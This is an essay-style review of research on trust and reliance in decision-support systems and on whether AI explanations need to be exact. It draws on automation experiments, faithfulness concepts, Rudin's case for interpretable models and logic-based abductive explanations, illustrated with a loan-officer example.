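# Trust in automation and the demand for exact explanations from AI systems

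## Trust, reliance and what makes an explanation exact

A decision-support system is a computer program that recommends a decision and leaves the final choice to a person. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, doctors to help with diagnosis, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied why people follow wrong recommendations or ignore right ones. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces that work from the early decision aids to AI. Many systems now also display reasons for their recommendations, and researchers disagree about how accurate those reasons must be, with some demanding that they be exact.

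Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for $20,000, and the system's *advice* is to refuse it. The advice is based on a *model*, a mathematical function that uses an applicant's data to predict the chance of default. The screen also shows an *explanation*: the applicant owes a lot relative to income and started a new job four months ago, but a long history with the bank counts in the applicant's favour. The officer makes the decision and is responsible for it. Either the advice or the explanation can be wrong, whether or not the other is right.

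The same explanation could take several forms. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share of the output, such as 12 percentage points of default risk for the debt, 5 for the new job and minus 4 for the history with the bank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as dividing credit or blame for a single prediction among the inputs. One widely used version from game theory, the *Shapley value*, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. For a medical scan or a photograph, attribution usually means a coloured overlay that highlights the regions with the most weight. A *rule* gives conditions under which the model produces its output, such as debt above 45% of income together with less than six months in the job. A *text explanation* gives the reasons in ordinary sentences.

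### Trust and reliance

Most research on the subject takes its idea of trust from engineering psychology. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Both conditions hold for the loan officer, who cannot know whether the applicant will repay and must account for a bad loan.

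Lee and See distinguish three bases for such trust. *Performance* is how often the system's advice has turned out right. *Process* is how the system works and whether its method suits the case. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the bank is using it for that; a model built for car loans may be a poor guide to mortgages. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) matches the three with ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that lead people to trust one another in an older model of organisations. An explanation bears mainly on process. This matters for the dispute about exactness because, in Lee and See's account, people reason from one basis to another and trust a system less when the bases are inconsistent. An officer who knows that the system has a good record may therefore trust it less after reading a reason that makes no sense.

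Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is behaviour, meaning what the officer does with the advice. Lee and See distinguish the two because reliance also depends on other things. An officer with sixty files to clear by five o'clock may follow advice from a system she distrusts, and one who trusts the system may still override it because she knows the applicant's employer. Self-confidence also matters, since people tend to do the work themselves when they trust their own judgement more than the machine. Lee and See use good *calibration* to mean that trust matches what the system can do. Trust can exceed the system's capability, as it did on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. It can also fall short, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

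How much people say they trust a system only partly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged, with advice from a system, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Their answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.425, for people's self-rated readiness to rely on a system. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for roughly 6% and 18% of the differences in how often people followed advice. Because the correlations compare different people, they don't show what a single person does after losing trust.

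### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, and *appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 applications and the officer, working alone, is right in 70. She gives up 10 correct decisions if she ignores the system and accepts 20 errors if she always follows it.

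The 10 is a net figure. If the officer and the system err independently, both are right in 56 applications, only the system in 24, only the officer in 14, and neither in 6. Abandoning the system therefore loses 24 correct decisions and gains 14. An officer who could always tell which of the two was right would decide 94 applications correctly.

People in experiments fall well short of that. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time. The system and the final decisions were both right 73% of the time, even though participants rejected about 27% of the advice. Since there were only two possible outcomes, the rejected advice must have been right about as often as it was wrong, so rejecting it made the decisions no more accurate than following the system every time.

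Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the measures can give very different impressions of the same person. Suppose the loan officer writes down her own answer before seeing the system's advice. She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches to the system's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where the system is right and in 7 of the 14 where it is wrong. She ends with 81 correct decisions, one more than the system alone.

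| Measure | What it counts | The officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 87 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the system's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 25 of 38 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 13 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 6 of 80 |
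| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to match right advice, out of all wrong first answers that met right advice | 18 of 24 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice, out of all right first answers that met wrong advice | 7 of 14 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement and switch fractions and for the two relative measures. Agreement and switching show how much the officer relies on the system, but not whether she should. The over-reliance score is also flawed, though less obviously, because in six of her 13 cases she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice, so the system did not lead her astray. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored every case, ten scored only cases where the person and the system had first disagreed, and two used a scheme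 based on whether the advice did good or harm. Thirteen of the 22 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. The worry behind the demand for exactness is mostly about under-reliance, the less studied of the two.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding text explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from participants following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

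Asking people for a first answer may also change the reliance it is meant to measure. Spillner and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the advice followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice immediately. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite.

All these scores face a deeper objection. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical data and identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If we grade by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy, counting reliance as appropriate when the person follows a system that she can expect to do better than she would. This is surely a fairer way to judge a loan officer. It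 is harder to use in an experiment, because someone has to decide what she could reasonably have expected, whereas grading by outcome requires only the correct answers.

### How an explanation can be wrong

"Wrong" covers several different faults here, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It produces the sort of reason a person would give, with no guarantee that the model used that reason.

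Faithfulness is also separate from factual correctness, which is whether the explanation's statements about the case are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that warns against confusing the two. Suppose the credit agency has mixed up the applicant with a namesake who missed three payments, and the model recommends refusal because of them. An explanation that cites three missed payments is faithful, because they did drive the output, but false, because this applicant missed none. Now suppose the model reacted to the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites heavy debts, which the applicant really has. That explanation is true but unfaithful. An officer who checks the explanation against the applicant's papers will catch the error about the missed payments, but that check can't show her that the model reacted to the postcode.

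A faulty explanation also doesn't show whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld point out that a model can give a wrong answer for a credible reason and a right answer for a bad one. An officer who rejects advice because its explanation is faulty will therefore sometimes reject a correct answer.

An *approximate* explanation estimates or simplifies an exact one. Twenty inputs can be added in more than two billion billion orders, so programs often estimate Shapley values from a sample of those orders, and a second run gives slightly different numbers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, repeated one such estimate 20 times and found that it settled more slowly when the inputs were more strongly correlated, as income, debt and savings generally are. A rule is approximate when it has exceptions. If the model recommends refusal for 95 of every 100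 applicants who meet the rule's conditions, its *rule precision* is 95%, and the officer's applicant may be one of the other five.

Explanations also leave things out. In the student experiment, the screen listed only the three facts that best matched the prediction, so it omitted facts that pointed the other way. Such a list can be one-sided even when every item on it is true and faithful. The full table of weights in a large linear model omits nothing, but Fok and Weld note that no one could use it to check a decision.

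The last fault is showing more digits than the estimate supports. *Numerical precision* is how finely someone states a number, and it has no bearing on whether the number is right. If repeated runs put the debt's contribution anywhere between 10 and 14 points, it would be better for the screen to show "about 12" than 12.37.

An *exact* explanation satisfies its definition fully, with no sampling error and no exceptions, but the definition still has to be the right one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values under two definitions, which differ in how they treat inputs whose values are assumed to be unknown. The definition that keeps the correlations between inputs gave body mass index a share of the credit, although the model had never used it, while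 the one that breaks the correlations gave it none. Both results were calculated correctly, so more computation would not remove the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. A scientist looking for causes in the data may want the version that spreads credit among related inputs, while an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan needs the one that is true to the model. They tested the loan case on records from the lending site LendingClub, and changing the inputs that the true-to-the-model version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the other version ranked highest.

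The choice of method matters at least as much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Anyone who demands an exact explanation therefore has to specify what it should be exact about.

### The demand for exactness as an argument

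The commonest argument for exact explanations is a chain with four links:

1. Users see the errors in an inexact explanation.
2. When they see an error, they trust the system less.
3. When they trust it less, they rely on it less.
4. When they rely on it less, their decisions get worse.

If all four claims hold, inexact explanations lead people to make fewer correct decisions, and designers should supply exact ones. The argument is only as strong as the weakest of these claims about people, each of which experiments can test.

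The officer may not know enough to notice an error in an explanation, because she cannot see the model. There is good evidence that errors by machines lead to distrust. Lee and See review many experiments in which faults lowered trust, but those faults were in what the automation did, not in an explanation of it. Trust can also attach to one part of a system, so an officer might stop believing the explanations and still follow the advice. The third link, from distrust to behaviour, is less certain because stated trust correlates only weakly with behaviour. The fourth depends on which advice she stops following. If she goes back to working alone, she makes 10 fewer correct decisions in 100, but if she becomes warier only where the advice is wrong, she makes more correct decisions.

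The argument also assumes that exactness removes the errors users see, though its defenders seldom say so. Exactness removes sampling error and exceptions to rules, but the namesake's missed payments would remain, and an exact and faithful explanation would show them to the officer. The officer would then be right to lose trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observe that research on explanation has mostly aimed to raise trust, although an explanation can be just as useful for showing that a prediction is wrong.

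A separate argument for exactness is that a wrong explanation misleads people who don't notice the error. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that if the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all, since the judge's belief has legal consequences. People seem to believe such explanations easily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites findings that people tend to accept long, plausible-sounding text explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise a system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The danger here is over-reliance, the opposite of what the chain predicts. The two arguments cannot both apply to the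 same reader and the same error, because the chain requires her to notice the error and this argument requires her to miss it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often people notice.

These arguments have led to four views. Some people accept the chain as it stands and hold that explanations must be free of error because visible errors drive users away. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation must match the model exactly, whether or not users would notice a mismatch, and that designers should therefore build models people can read directly. Others believe that a good approximation serves people better than an exact account. They can draw on Jacovi and Goldberg, who think strict faithfulness is unattainable and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether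 the explanation helps the person check the advice.

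## The case that visible errors drive users away

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, made the earliest experimental case for removing every error that users can see. They worry about *disuse*, which happens when operators see a good but imperfect machine fail, go back to working by hand, and get worse results.

### Faults in a simulated dairy

The best-known early experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius flows on as finished product, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can set the pump's flow rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller. The time the pump spends under automatic control is a direct measure of reliance, which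 researchers can compare with the trust she reports.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, introduced faults into the pump and its display. In some sessions the pump delivered a different rate from the one the operator requested. In others it worked properly, but the display showed the wrong rate. The pump and the display could each be exact, have a constant error (always the same proportion too high), or have an error that varied at random, which made nine versions of the plant.

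Six engineering students ran the plant. They trusted the exact pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a random error least. Errors in the display had the same effect. Muir and Moray concluded that "any sign of incompetence" reduced trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. The students used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they didn't.

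Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in Japan and repeated the experiment twice. The constant error was 10%, and the random error in the pump had a standard deviation of 2%. The effects on trust were much weaker than in the original.

| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, first replication | Jieun Lee, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
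| Participants | 6 engineering students, all men | 12 students, all men | 12 engineering students, half of them women |
| Pump errors | Constant error lowered trust, random error lowered it further | No clear effect on trust | No clear effect on trust |
| Display errors | Constant error lowered trust, random error lowered it further | Random error lowered trust | Random error lowered trust |
| Time under automatic control | 12% | 64% | 27% |

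In the first replication, a random error in the display lowered average trust modestly, from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale. This result comes from nine of the twelve participants, because Lee left out the three who let the plant crash. In the second replication, a constant pump error cut participants' average score, the percentage of milk pasteurised, from 89.6 to 83.6 but did not clearly change how much they trusted the pump.

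Lee thinks that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, when Muir and Moray's students worked the plant by hand nearly 90% of the time. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny, and the replications also differed from the original in culture and in whether participants could earn a bonus. The original finding that any fault lowers trust now looks too strong.

### How trust falls and recovers

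A single rating can't show how a fault changes trust over time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives the example of two people who report the same level of trust at one moment but whose trust is changing in different ways. John Lee, who later co-wrote the Lee and See review, and Neville Moray had already followed operators of the milk plant from trial to trial. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) describes four such experiments. Brief and continuing faults both affected trust over several trials.

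Lee and See describe this pattern with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = (L − T) / τ

Here T is the operator's trust, L is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept behaving as it does now, and τ is the time constant for how quickly trust adjusts. Suppose trust stands at 80, a lasting fault would bring it down to 50, and τ is three trials. Trust falls to about 71 after one trial, 61 after three and 51 after nine. The first trial causes the largest single drop, but most of the total loss comes after it. If the fault is repaired after the first trial, trust climbs back to about 77 within three more trials.

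In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust didn't fully recover, although the equation implies that it eventually would. Lee and See suggest this may be because an operator who has taken over the pump can no longer watch the automatic controller work, so she doesn't find out that it has improved. Distrust can sustain itself in this way, and a small difference in initial trust may leave one operator relying on the controller completely and another not using it at all.

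The loan officer has an advantage here because the advice appears on every file whether or not she follows it, so she can keep comparing it with her own opinion. But she often can't find out whether she or the advice was right, since an applicant she refuses never gets the chance to repay.

If a fault continued, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Similarly, attributions that change with every run might do more harm than a simplification that is always wrong in the same way. The dairy research did not test this idea, and if true, it would support making explanations consistent more than making them exact.

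These experiments also give the best evidence that a loss of trust changes behaviour. John Lee's statistical model combined trust, confidence in one's own skill and each operator's general bias for or against automation. It explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. The questionnaires about trust in AI advice explained far less, but the comparison is unfair because John Lee followed the same operators over many trials and trust was only one part of the model. In Jieun Lee's first replication, trust alone correlated at 0.31 with time under automatic control, which explains about 10% of the variation.

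Self-confidence can also change how much an error damages trust. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. An experienced loan officer might therefore abandon a flawed system sooner than a trainee. Her confidence may also be misplaced. In another experiment Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

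### Rejecting advice that is better than one's own

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, studied a task closer to the loan officer's than running a pump, since it involved deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated aid to help them. They initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

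Supporters of exact explanations can cite the first part of this result, but the second part weakens their case. The students regained trust in an aid that still made mistakes after receiving only a general account of its weakness. If the same holds for loan officers, a bank could keep their trust by telling them where the system tends to go wrong, which is much easier than making every explanation exact.

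People lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes errors on easy tasks than when it makes them only on difficult ones. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for finding targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on easy ones as well, and the easy errors were either misses or false alarms. People who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

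An obvious mistake is poor evidence of how a program does on hard cases, because what is easy for a person may be hard for a program, and the reverse. But users might judge a program as they would a colleague, and a colleague who can't spot a soldier standing in the open is unlikely to spot one in the bushes. In the loan office, the screen might show that an applicant started work four months ago when the file shows four years. Factual mistakes in explanations are often this obvious, because the officer has the correct fact in front of her. This seems to me the strongest reason to suspect that a few bad explanations could do a lot of damage.

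The finding best known outside engineering comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a study of forecasting. Participants made predictions such as how well business students would do, based on their admissions data. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake.

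Later work narrows the claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with people avoiding algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail beforehand. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they tend to prefer the human. The meta-analysis concerns the general choice between AI and people, so it can't show how much seeing an error adds to people's reluctance to use AI.

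Dietvorst and his colleagues also had participants choose to rely entirely on either the model or the person. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they let participants adjust the model's forecasts, and many more chose to use it, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. A loan officer can always deviate from the system's advice, so the all-or-nothing choice probably overstates how readily she would give up on it.

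### The expectation of a near-perfect machine

The usual explanation for why one mistake counts for so much is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. A machine's mistake contradicts that expectation, so users notice it, remember it and come to think the machine is worse than it is. A colleague's mistake does little to change their opinion because they already expect colleagues to make mistakes. Lee and See cite earlier work by Dzindolet's group in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found it imperfect. Participants also said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to reject help from the automated aids.

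Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested part of this account. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score, from 0% to 100%. Three scores were accurate, judged against ratings from a pilot study, and three were 40% too low. After giving their own rating, participants reported how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had "returned a value that I expected".

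Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 when the algorithm's scores were accurate and 2.53 when they were inaccurate. In the statistical analysis, surprise accounted for all of this difference, as inaccurate scores surprised people and those who were surprised trusted the algorithm less. Surprise explained less of the change in behaviour. Participants' ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 15 points when it was accurate and 27 when it was not, and surprise accounted for only 5.3 points of that 12.3-point gap. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, as a possible reason why behaviour did not follow the same pattern as trust.

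The experiment supports the idea that surprise lowers trust, but it doesn't show that people expect near perfection. Hunsicker and colleagues didn't ask participants beforehand what they expected. Someone who thought the algorithm mediocre would still be surprised by a very low score for an applicant whose CV looked good. The order of cause and effect is also uncertain, since participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together. Hunsicker and colleagues' preregistered plan had perceived competence as the mediator, and they made surprise the mediator while writing the paper.

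A bigger difficulty with using these results as a case against visible errors is that participants moved further from the wrong scores, which is what a good decision-maker should do. The harm in the human-factors argument comes from rejecting right advice after seeing wrong advice. Participants also departed from the accurate scores, and Hunsicker and colleagues note that this would have made their decisions less accurate. But the averages combine people who saw the accurate scores first with people who saw them second, so they don't show whether earlier errors caused this.

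It is also not certain that people judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators delegated work either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller did the work in both cases. When performance declined, trust dropped quickly in both. This is hard to reconcile with Dietvorst's finding that people lose less confidence in a person than in a machine after the same mistake. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict, but the expectation that machines will be perfect remains only one of several possible explanations for the loss of trust.

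### How much error people tolerate

Not every visible error drives people away. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, reviewed 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. They estimated that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. Above that level, people generally did better with the aid than without it, which they could hardly have done if they had abandoned it at the first mistake.

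Wickens and Dixon's 70% figure describes how well people perform, not when they lose trust. Lee and See collect three estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply: 90%, 70% and 60%. They conclude that no single level leads to distrust, because trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on the user's expectations. The loan system is right 80% of the time, which is above Wickens and Dixon's threshold but within the range where some users might lose trust.

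Early errors can do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See report that when automation is unreliable at first, people trust it and rely on it less even after it improves. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. A bank that wants its officers to trust a system might therefore do more good by testing it thoroughly before they start using it than by refining every later explanation.

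Trust can also recover faster than it did in Lee and Moray's plant. Jieun Lee describes several driving studies in which trust returned fully as people gained experience with the system. In one, a car occasionally asked drivers to take over because of a system failure. Each request briefly reduced trust, but it kept rising over the drive as a whole. These drivers had plenty of error-free driving to weigh against each failure, whereas someone who consults a system twice a year has much less error-free experience.

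Trust doesn't always fall when an AI's advice gets worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with what they believed was advice from an AI. In one version, participants sorted abstract figures according to rules they didn't know, and in the other they judged whether pictures were real or fake. Peters and Scharlau ran each version in a laboratory and online, with 131 participants in all, and made the advice much less accurate during one phase. Participants reported more trust and less distrust after the advice had got worse, the opposite of what Peters and Scharlau had predicted.

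A likely reason is that the participants couldn't tell which advice was wrong. Someone who doesn't know the rule for sorting the figures has little to check the advice against, whereas an operator who sets a pump to one rate and reads another on the screen sees the discrepancy immediately. If so, the experiment doesn't contradict the claim that visible errors reduce trust, but it shows that errors can be frequent without being visible, and the claim doesn't cover such errors.

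Peters and Scharlau also told half the participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically. They expected this instruction to help people reject wrong advice, but it made performance worse. It is therefore doubtful that general warnings help users who miss errors.

Reassurance has the opposite risk, that people will trust a system more than they should. In Dzindolet's experiments, knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. Lee and See give a similar example from research on alarms. False alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms cancelled the effect. An officer who learns that the system "sometimes misreads irregular income" may feel that she understands its mistakes and follow it more, although its error rate hasn't changed. If the aim is appropriate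 reliance, this is a failure, even though the officer's trust has recovered.

### From errors in advice to errors in explanations

Nearly all these experiments varied what the machine did or recommended. The students looking for soldiers and the people forecasting grades never received correct advice with a wrong reason attached. Anyone who cites this research to support a demand for exact explanations has to assume that a faulty reason damages trust in the same way as a faulty recommendation.

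The demand for exact explanations assumes that people will predict failure from a poor account of a system's workings. Lee and See's idea that people judge a system's performance partly by its process gives this assumption some support, but the evidence they report shows people drawing conclusions about the workings from a failure instead. In Lee and Moray's plant study, the presence of a fault had its greatest effect on ratings of the machine's process.

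The faulty displays in the dairy come closest to a direct test, because a display that misreports a working pump is somewhat like an explanation that misreports a sound decision. Random display errors lowered trust in the original experiment and in both replications. Jieun Lee concludes that trust depended more on how the system presented information than on how it functioned. But a flow-rate display reports what the pump is doing without explaining why. An operator who sets the pump to 20 litres a second and reads 22 can't tell from the screen whether the display or the pump is at fault, so the participants may have been doubting the pump.

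Muir and Moray's results on the spread of distrust don't settle the question either. Distrust of one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component. The effect of a bad explanation may thus depend on what the officer thinks produced it. She may doubt both the advice and the reasons if she believes they come from one program, but if she knows that a separate program estimates the reasons afterwards, she may ignore them and keep following the advice.

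Hunsicker and colleagues included faulty explanations, but only alongside faulty scores. Half their participants saw a bar chart showing how five features affected each score, and when the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. One chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV listed fluent English. Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who saw none.

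## The case that an explanation must match the model exactly

Unlike the argument from visible errors, two other arguments for exactness apply even when people never notice that an explanation is wrong, because they concern how the explanation relates to the model. Cynthia Rudin argues that if an explanation sometimes disagrees with the model, nobody can trust it in any particular case. Joao Marques-Silva, who works on automated reasoning, argues that an explanation should come with a proof when the stakes are high.

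### An explanation that is right nine times out of ten

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses *black box* to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. A common way to explain one is to build a second, simpler model that gives mostly the same outputs. Rudin argues that this second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it computed exactly what the black box computes, people could use it instead of the black box.

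Suppose the simple model agrees with the bank's model on 90% of applications. It then misrepresents the bank's model on the other 10%, and the loan officer doesn't know whether a given application is one of them. Rudin concludes that the officer can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far, because the model's past results, which the officer can check without any explanation, may give her good grounds to trust it. The 10% is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because a program can run both models on the same application and withhold the explanation whenever their answers differ.

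Running both models doesn't help when they reach the same answer in different ways, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most such programs use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, which would then wrongly appear to be the reason for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Even a model that matched every COMPAS score could be wrong about how COMPAS produced them. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions"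 than explanations.

Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly, so that the model is its own explanation. To predict rearrest, COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts it equally well. Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team much more, because it exposed mistakes in the data.

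If readable models are generally as accurate as black boxes, requiring exact explanations sacrifices almost no accuracy, and the case for requiring them is very strong. Rudin claims that readable models are this accurate mainly for data organised into meaningful inputs, such as a loan application's, and writes that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, agree that designers should prefer readable models where they can, but add that complex models predict better in many situations and that those models need explaining after the fact.

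For such models, Rudin's claim that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful is true only of an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A statement about one loan application can be exactly true even if nobody could read the model, as in "With this income and this credit record, the model approves the loan whatever the collateral."

### Explanations that come with a proof

Marques-Silva wants statements of that kind. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), he complains that the popular methods can produce an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. Suppose the officer reads that the model refused an applicant because of high debts and a new job, but the model has approved someone else with the same debts and an equally new job. The explanation must have left out whatever made the difference. Marques-Silva thinks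 such explanations are useless in practice and could be catastrophic in safety-critical work, where errors can kill people. He is also concerned with the uses that EU documents class as high-risk, including credit decisions and law enforcement.

A model small enough to check by hand illustrates his alternative. It approves a loan application if the applicant has sufficient income and either a clean credit record or collateral, meaning property the bank can take if the borrower doesn't repay. One applicant has all three, so the model approves the loan.

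An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. Write f for the model, a for the applicant and S for a set of inputs. S guarantees the output if

f(x) = f(a) for every possible applicant x who matches a on all the inputs in S

and S is minimal if this stops being true when any input is removed from it. Here income with the clean record is one abductive explanation, and income with the collateral is another. Income alone is not enough, and all three together are more than enough.

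Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give a simple procedure for finding one. It starts with every input fixed at the applicant's value, then frees them one at a time and looks for a counterexample:

1. The program frees the collateral and searches for an applicant with sufficient income and a clean record whom the model refuses. No such applicant is possible, so the collateral stays free.
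2. It frees the record as well, and searches for an applicant with sufficient income whom the model refuses. It finds one who has neither a clean record nor collateral, so it fixes the record again.
3. It frees income and finds an applicant with a clean record but too little income, whom the model refuses. It fixes income again and reports income with the record.

The procedure searches with a *solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. In the first step, the constraints describe the model, an applicant with sufficient income and a clean record, and a refusal. Any values that satisfy them are a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, it has proved that income and the record guarantee approval. It needn't try every applicant, because it can rule out whole groups at once. The procedure needs only one search per input,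 although *FAME* (2026) describes the computation this reasoning requires as a major hurdle for large neural networks.

The guarantee is attractive wherever someone has to certify a system, which is why *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends abductive explanations for aerospace and structural engineering. For the loan officer, it means that the model approves every applicant with the same income and record, so a refusal would show that the software has a fault.

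Even a proven explanation can depend on the order in which the program frees features. If the program had freed the record before the collateral, it would have reported income with collateral instead. Both explanations are exact, but an officer who sees only the first may wrongly conclude that the collateral did not help the applicant. Listing every abductive explanation would solve this but make the report longer.

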